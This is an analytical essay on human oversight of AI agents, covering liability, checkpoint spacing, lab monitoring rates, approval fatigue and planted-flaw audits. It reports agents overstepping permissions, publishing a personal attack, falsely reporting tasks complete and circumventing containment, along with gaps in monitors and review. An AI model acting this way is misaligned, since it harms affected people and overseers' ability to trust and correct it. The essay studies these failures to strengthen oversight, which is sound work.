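In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the reduced fare.

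Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned as follows:

1. An airline owes its customers a duty to take reasonable care that what it tells them is accurate.
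2. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it, because customers have no duty to check one part of a website against another.
5. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, so the wrong answer caused a loss.

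He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. His decision does not bind other courts, and he did not say whether any manager was to blame or whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier.

The chatbot case still weakens the argument from accountability, because the airline had to pay for an answer that no employee had approved. If residents only needed somebody to compensate them, the city could answer for its planner without any councillor reading the plan. The argument is stronger if accountability also means explaining the choice and being able to make a different one, since a company that pays for a chatbot's mistake may be unable to do either.

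### Liability that follows the planning

Air Canada was the only party on its side of the case, but when an agent works through many steps, its user, its developer and the organisation that runs it may each blame another. *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes that courts examine who directed the planning that led to the harmful step. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that people act together when, among other things, their plans interlock and each adjusts to the other. Yao uses Bratman's conditions to find where the agent's actions departed from what the user had authorised, without claiming that an AI system can be a partner in Bratman's sense.

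| Interaction | Who directs the planning | Example | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | A calculator or text editor | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply |
| Joint planning, with the AI following instructions | A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed overnight to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | Mainly the developer or deployer, unless the user knowingly approved the means |
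| Joint planning, with the person following the AI | The AI recommends and a person acts | Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | Shared, depending on what the system disclosed and what the lawyers checked |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, a scenario based on lawsuits | The developer, even without proof of carelessness |

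The categories apply to individual steps, so one incident can fall under several. In Yao's fourth case, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs and blog, which was joint planning. Writing the attack was closer to drift. Publishing it without review was a further failure, because the system should have required confirmation first.

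To classify a step, a court would read the agent's log to determine whether a person set an overall objective and whether a chain of subgoals connects that objective to the harmful step. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent did something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation.

Existing law has a model for each answer. A client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable if the contractor works carelessly. A professional who relies on a consultant has to question the advice, but can do so only if the consultant reveals how uncertain it is. An employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic.

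For the bus plan, the council set the goal and the planner chose the means, but the committee approved them. On Yao's approach, which is a clear improvement on treating every signature alike, this approval should count against the city only for what the committee knowingly approved. The city would be answerable for the evening cuts if they were on the first page of the report, but more of the liability would stay with the company if they appeared only on page 340. Like the lawyers, the committee acted on a machine's advice, so it would also matter whether the report disclosed the weak evening forecasts and whether anyone asked about them.

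The proposal relies on separating what the user wants from how the agent provides it, but choosing the means often settles part of the goal. The contractor rule could also encourage a city to supervise its planner less, since clients who leave the method to a contractor are safer from liability than those who supervise closely. Yao partly addresses this by assigning users some of the fault when they knowingly grant an agent sweeping powers. If the city configured and ran the planner itself, it would be the deployer as well as the user, so it would still bear some of the liability.

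The logs are a further difficulty because the company most likely to be sued usually controls them. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. A proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to keep tamper-evident logs and to build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show sources and uncertainty, and check during long tasks that they are still pursuing the user's goal. Yao concedes that users may click through confirmations out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases.

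California has already enacted a narrower rule, AB 316, which prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. The law leaves courts to divide liability among the people and companies involved.

### Reviewing experts without being one

Liability law would probably do little to help the night nurse. Courts seldom award damages to people who lose a bus service because of an elected council's policy choice. They are more willing to consider whether a public body made its choice properly, which is a matter for administrative law.

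Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with the expert agencies that administrative law controls. He is writing about AI that helps to govern AI, but the comparison also fits the bus planner. In the United States, Congress creates agencies to make rules in technical fields. An agency knows more about its field than Congress or the courts, and it may drift from its purpose, for example when the industry it regulates gains too much influence over it. The law has several ways of dealing with this:

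- Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance.
- The agency must announce a proposed rule, invite comments from the public and take them into account.
- It must give its actual reasons for a decision, not a justification invented afterwards.
- Courts check whether it gave reasons and considered all the evidence, even when they can't judge whether its technical answer is right.

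Under such rules, "quicker journeys to jobs" might be clear enough to guide the planner, but ending a district's evening service might need an explicit instruction from the council. A comment period would let the night nurse describe shifts that the ticket records don't show. A judge who knew nothing about timetabling could still see that the report did not cover evening travel, and send the plan back.

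The balance between agencies and courts is unsettled. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' long-standing practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. Caputo still thinks that AI may be easier to oversee than a human agency, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning. This would help only if the reasons they found were the ones that produced the decision. In the loan experiment, for instance, nationality shaped the summaries but was never mentioned in them.

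An AI system can also write reasons with very little effort. A human agency may spend months preparing to defend a rule, and that effort discourages poorly justified rules. An AI planner could answer every public comment in an afternoon, at any length. A court that checked only whether the answers existed would learn almost nothing about whether anyone had considered the estate.

Unlike a planner, an agency also has a director whom legislators can question. The comparison therefore works best if the agency is compared to the city's transport department, with the planner as the department's tool. Caputo suggests a similar division of work for setting the thresholds at which companies must test their AI systems for danger. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. In the bus case, the department's director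 would have to present the reasons for the network as her own. If a judge asked why the estate was losing its evening buses and she could only read aloud from the planner's report, the judge would have good grounds for sending the plan back.

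## Which judgments people keep and when they check

A transport director who must defend a bus network as her own has to examine it while she can still change it. She can't examine all of it, so the city has to decide which judgments to keep for people and how long the software may work before someone checks. Li and colleagues derive a formula for that interval.

### How far apart the checks can be

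Suppose the software builds timetables one route at a time. In each step it drafts a timetable, tests it against the drivers' contracts and fixes whatever fails. Let p be the lowest probability that a step comes out right when every earlier step was right. The derivation is short:

1. The probability that L steps in a row are all right is at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.
2. The city chooses a target t, the probability that a whole stretch is right before anyone checks it. It needs p^L ≥ t.
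3. Taking logarithms gives L × ln p ≥ ln t.
4. Because p is less than 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality round: L ≤ ln t ÷ ln p.

The longest stretch is therefore the whole-number part of ln t ÷ ln p.

| Probability that a step is right (p) | Target for the stretch (t) | ln t ÷ ln p | Longest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13.51 | 13 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.05 | 2 steps |
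| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68.97 | 68 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10.48 | 10 steps |

For 30 routes and a target of 0.9, the city would need three checks if p is 0.99 and fifteen if it is 0.95. A better planner can therefore work longer between checks. The city can also check less often without better software if it accepts a lower target. With p at 0.99, lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.5 lengthens the stretch between checks from 10 steps to 68.

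The steps don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier ones. The other assumptions are more demanding: each stretch must start from a correct position, a step must count as wrong if it does irreversible damage, and p must hold in all the conditions the software will meet. Somebody also has to measure p. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99, the city would need to see about 300 steps without an error, and whoever marked them would have to be able to recognise an error.

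The target t covers only the work before a check, and what happens next depends on the checker. Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task with p at 0.95 and a checkpoint at least every 13 steps, which makes eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint finds and repairs an existing error 99% of the time, the probability that any of them leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. Few human reviewers are that good. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw a flowchart of an agent's work recognised only 39% of its wrong answers. With 39% in place of 99%, the upper bound rises from 3.8% to about 94%. The spacing formula still gives 13 steps, because the checker's ability is not one of its inputs.

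In the same example, a single check at the end has an upper bound of only 1%, but this doesn't show that the seven earlier checks are pointless. The 3.8% includes errors that a later checkpoint repairs, while the 1% includes only errors that remain at the end. The 1% also depends on one reviewer being able to find and repair whatever went wrong in 100 steps, and some errors, such as the sale of a depot, can't be undone by a reviewer.

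### Five kinds of task

The spacing of checks matters most in long tasks where one error leads to others. For other work, a different kind of check may be better. Li and colleagues grade tasks by how well anyone can verify the output, how long the work takes, how hard it is to reverse, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much accountability the decision carries. They then describe five tiers, which the table applies to the bus project.

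| Tier | Example from the bus project | Where people's judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A program can verify every output | Confirming that a roster gives drivers their legal rest | Before the work starts, when people approve the rule and the program that checks it |
| 2. People can audit samples | Sorting passengers' complaints by urgency | In regular audits, for which people choose the samples and supply the right answers |
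| 3. Long, open-ended work | Running the changeover to the new network | At spaced checkpoints and before irreversible actions |
| 4. Setting a goal | Choosing between access to jobs and school attendance | In the council's decision, with analysis from the AI system |
| 5. Decisions that need an accountable signature | Certifying that a rebuilt junction is safe | In the sign-off by a qualified person |

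In tier 1, people may not need to check anything while the software runs, but they have to make sure the rule matches what they want. In tier 2, the meaning of the data can change while the data look the same. "The 9 p.m. bus didn't come" is a minor complaint if another bus follows twenty minutes later, but an urgent one if the new timetable has made it the last bus of the day. A monitor that flags only unusual complaints would miss this change.

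Tier 3 also needs automatic safeguards for events too fast for a person to handle. In tier 5, a signature is useful only if the signer has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse. One project can fall into several tiers at once, so whether "the bus planner" needs human approval is too broad a question. A city could leave the rosters to a program, audit the complaints every month, and reserve the choice of goal for the council.

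### Oversight before the agent acts

The spacing formula also assumes that a stretch of work is right if every step in it is right. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives a counterexample. An agent that manages a research leader's correspondence declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would reject that pattern, even though she could have inspected any single refusal and approved it.

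More frequent checks of single steps won't reveal such a pattern. The paper therefore recommends that people shape the agent's work beforehand by writing what it calls a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the bus planner, they could look like this:

- **Purposes:** quicker journeys to jobs, including late shifts, with hospital access taking priority if the two conflict.
- **Limits on authority:** the planner may redraw routes, but it may not negotiate with drivers or dispose of property.
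- **Considerations for cases the rules don't settle:** people without cars should be able to keep their jobs.
- **Triggers for asking a person:** the planner stops if any district has lost more than a tenth of its evening service since the council's last review.

The trigger in this example counts losses since the last review instead of losses in a single change, so it would catch a planner that removed one stop a month.

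People cannot write a complete agenda, partly because many of their commitments come with their jobs. A research leader has a duty to supervise her students whether or not she tells her software about it, and she may notice that she left it out only when she sees whom the software has turned away. She can then add the duty to the next agenda.

The arrangement places three requirements on the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, since a closed list of rules will not cover every case. They must be able to inspect the agent's record as a whole. According to the paper, a million justifications that no human can read would not meet this requirement. They must also be able to change the agenda quickly enough to affect the work they inspect next. If a high-risk system can't meet these requirements, the paper recommends postponing its use.

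This account is philosophical and includes no experiment comparing agents with and without such an agenda. To show problems with current practice, it cites a live test in which researchers found eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. Inspection that relied on those agents' own reports would have improved nothing. But the account covers a danger that checkpoint spacing leaves out, and a council can use both by writing the agenda first, spacing the checks by the formula, and looking at the accumulated pattern at every check.

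The paper also holds that if the council's agenda turned out to be inadequate, whoever set it would have to explain and justify it to those affected. This applies even if they did nothing blameworthy, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the committee's chair would owe the estate an explanation even if nobody could fairly discipline her.

### What AI companies hand over

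AI companies delegate more to agents than most organisations do. An Apollo Research report by Pistillo and colleagues calls the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents "Handoff", and separates four functions.

| Function | What it covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, preparing training data | Mostly agents. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged by November 2026 |
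| Review | Monitoring agents' conduct, checking their work | AI monitors screen the activity, and people look at selected cases |
| Direction-setting | Choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them | People set the broad direction, while agents get better at proposing experiments |
| Authorisation | Approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deploying a model | Senior people |

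Under human-centred autonomy, agents would choose many of the experiments (planning) before they took over review (evaluation). The companies have mostly done the reverse, since people still set the direction of research but see only a small part of what the agents do. As with AI critics, this fits the principle only if people keep the authority to set the standard and decide whether work meets it.

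*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. It was fully autonomous in none of the measured work. More than 90% of the work was at least at the "AI collaborates" level, where agents do large pieces under close human direction.

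The definition of "leads" is close to human-centred autonomy, although the word suggests a transfer of authority. The AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore shows that planning and execution are moving quickly to AI. It does not show that people have stopped evaluating, or how well they evaluate.

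The figure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on Claude's own judgments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July, Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Having outsiders rate a sample would show whether those judgments are sound, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures. Second, the average can hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI might lead every task in one line while people remain involved in most work elsewhere, and they propose that companies report each line separately.

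### How much of the work people see

The figures for review are much smaller. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what agents did) each week, which is only one or two of every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People examine about 50, or between one in a million and one in two million of the total. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding records reached further review.

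These numbers cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out other checks, such as an engineer reading the code they asked for. Within safety review, AI monitors choose nearly everything people see, which is the shortlist problem again. If the monitors fail to recognise some kind of misconduct, people could review 50 transcripts a week for years without seeing an example.

One remedy would be to pick some of the transcripts at random. Ten a week would give 520 a year. If the monitors were missing a problem that occurs in one transcript in 200, the random sample would have about a 93% chance of including it at least once. The sample would almost certainly miss a problem that occurs once in a million transcripts, so the company would still depend on its monitors to catch problems that rare.

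The timing of a check matters too. Anthropic also has a system that checks actions before agents carry them out. IT之家 reports that in August the system blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion decisions. This works as a checkpoint, although a machine operates it. If a monitor flags an action only afterwards, the agent can continue. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

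A sudden increase in flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for reviewers who handle 50 a week. Clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but the new reviewers would have to learn the work while the agents kept working.

### Approving every action

Users of coding agents have had far more practice at approving things than city councillors have. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

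Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

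The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 commands. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed only six that a tester had stopped. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, an increase of less than one percentage point.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a problem for any rule that adds checkpoints to increase safety. In the model used by Li and colleagues, each checkpoint is equally good at finding errors whether there are eight or eighty, but people who click through requests may check less well as checkpoints are added.

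The study's testers may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a real database, because they worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limitations to justify asking people about everything.

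In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the designers remove the agent's explanations so that these can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

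In the March tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The hard part was determining how far the user's permission extended, and when a request is vague, only the user can settle that.

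Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This doesn't establish that they reject the right plans, and the higher rate may partly reflect how easy it is to ask for another draft. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want than with repeated requests to approve commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people who knew more about the subject got more work out of the agent with each instruction. People may therefore use their attention best by judging the plan and the occasional high-stakes step, and leaving routine commands to a classifier. For the bus changeover, that would mean asking the committee about the network and the depot, but not about four hundred timetable files.

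### Why the human steps come under pressure

Even a well-chosen human check takes time, and it takes up a larger share of the total as everything else gets faster. Amdahl's law, the rule about slow steps that came up in the debate over tools and agents, gives the size of the effect. If people account for a share h of the original time and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

new time ÷ old time = h + (1 − h) ÷ s

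Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of experiments and 10 days of human decisions, including 5 days for a final review. If agents make the experiments 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days. Human decisions now take up 92% of that time. Dropping the final review would save 46% of the project's time, up from 5% before, even though the reviewers work no slower.

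By June 2026, human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps human review may fall behind a rival that drops it. Some companies also expect an early lead to grow by itself once AI helps to build its successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a possible end point at which AI designs and develops its own successor without people, but says this is not inevitable.

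The calculation includes only time and leaves out the mistakes the review is meant to prevent. Suppose the final review removes a 20% chance of having to repeat the project. At the old speed, repeating everything except the review would take 95 days, so the review takes 5 days and saves 19 on average. At the new speed, repeating the same work would take 5.9 days, so the review still takes 5 days but saves only about 1.2. The company is right to drop the review if lost time is the only harm from a mistake, but if a mistake could put an unsafe model into use, faster experiments don't reduce the benefit of preventing it.

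Competition could therefore improve how people spend their time by removing checks on work that is easy to repeat. The danger is that the same pressure applies to checks on irreversible steps. A company can reduce those checks without anybody proposing to abandon oversight, by choosing a lower target t and using the spacing formula correctly.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a group at ExxonMobil, describes a procedure that makes such a change harder to miss. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its freedom. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of freedom, and go down a level if it isn't. When an agent improves, its limit rises, but it gets more freedom only if somebody decides to grant it. The group applied this to one of its own data-engineering agents and kept the agent below the level it was capable of. The procedure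 doesn't prevent bad decisions, such as a manager granting too much freedom out of fear of a competitor.

A single company can do little about the race. Anthropic says it expects its measurements would change if companies coordinated to slow frontier development, as its chief executive has proposed. Pistillo and colleagues focus on the more modest aim of letting governments see how much each company has delegated. Two of their proposed measures directly concern human judgment.

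### Publishing the decisions that people reserve

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that each company disclose which consequential decisions it will keep in human hands however capable its agents become. Their examples include large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would also report any such decision that an agent made anyway. Outsiders can't currently tell what the companies have committed to. Anthropic has said it is considering human review and approval of "certain decisions" but has not named them.

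Publishing a list of the decisions reserved for people takes little effort. If a company quietly removed a decision, journalists and regulators could compare the old version with the new one. A city's list might include changing the planner's goal, ending evening service in a district, selling property, and reducing the number of checks. Keeping that last decision with people protects the others, because a city that lets its software decide how often people check it gives up more control than it would by letting the software choose any single route.

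However, the list covers only what somebody recognises as a decision. An agent that enlarges an experiment by a fifth every week will have made it more than six times as large in ten weeks, perhaps without ever asking for a large training run. Entries therefore need thresholds for running totals. Companies might also fill the list with decisions they would never have delegated. The informative entries are those that would slow them down, such as a rule that no agent may relax the monitoring of another.

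Software can also break a rule that is only written down. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents have already circumvented restrictions meant to contain them. Where possible, the city should block the planner from making reserved decisions, for instance by denying it access to the system that signs contracts. This causes little inconvenience when the decisions are rare, and it works even if the planner misreads the list of reserved decisions.

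Reserving a decision for people also guarantees only that they give the final yes or no. The data analysts had every decision reserved for them, yet they followed their agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time. A company could truthfully report that people authorised every deployment even if agents wrote the proposals, summarised the test results and recommended the answer.

### Planting flawed proposals

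Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test whether approvers still judge for themselves by deliberately inserting flawed proposals and measuring how many the approvers reject. Other fields already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't.

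Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on AI monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's study of permission requests shows that testing people is feasible and that the results can be surprising, since nobody could have worked out the 13.6% figure from the 97% approval rate.

The method works best for frequent decisions. With more than a thousand testers, Anthropic could measure the catch rate to within about two percentage points. A transport committee might see only a dozen major proposals a year. If the city planted four flawed ones and the committee caught two, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The most consequential approvals are the rarest, so they are the hardest to test. Several cities could pool their results, or committees could practise on old proposals with known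 faults, though councillors who know it is an exercise will probably read more carefully than usual.

A test must include sound proposals too, because otherwise a committee that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted flaws also have to vary, because councillors who learn that the test always involves a missing depot will become good at finding only that flaw. If the software that wrote the plan also writes the flaws, it may leave out the kinds of mistake it can't detect.

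Judgments of value are harder to test with planted flaws, because a flaw has to be a flaw by some standard, and the principle matters most where people disagree about the standard. The city can partly avoid this problem by using the committee's own standard. If the councillors have written down that every district keeps an evening bus, an auditor can plant a plan whose annex breaks this rule. Where no option is wrong, the auditor could instead randomly vary which one the planner recommends and see how often the committee chooses it. This measures the planner's influence without requiring anyone to know the right answer.

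Councillors would have to agree to such tests in advance, and the auditor would have to withdraw each planted plan before it took effect. A low score could mean that reviewers were careless or that they were overworked. To find out which, the city could give half of them an extra week with the proposal. If that half caught many more flaws, the city would know that the deadline was too short.
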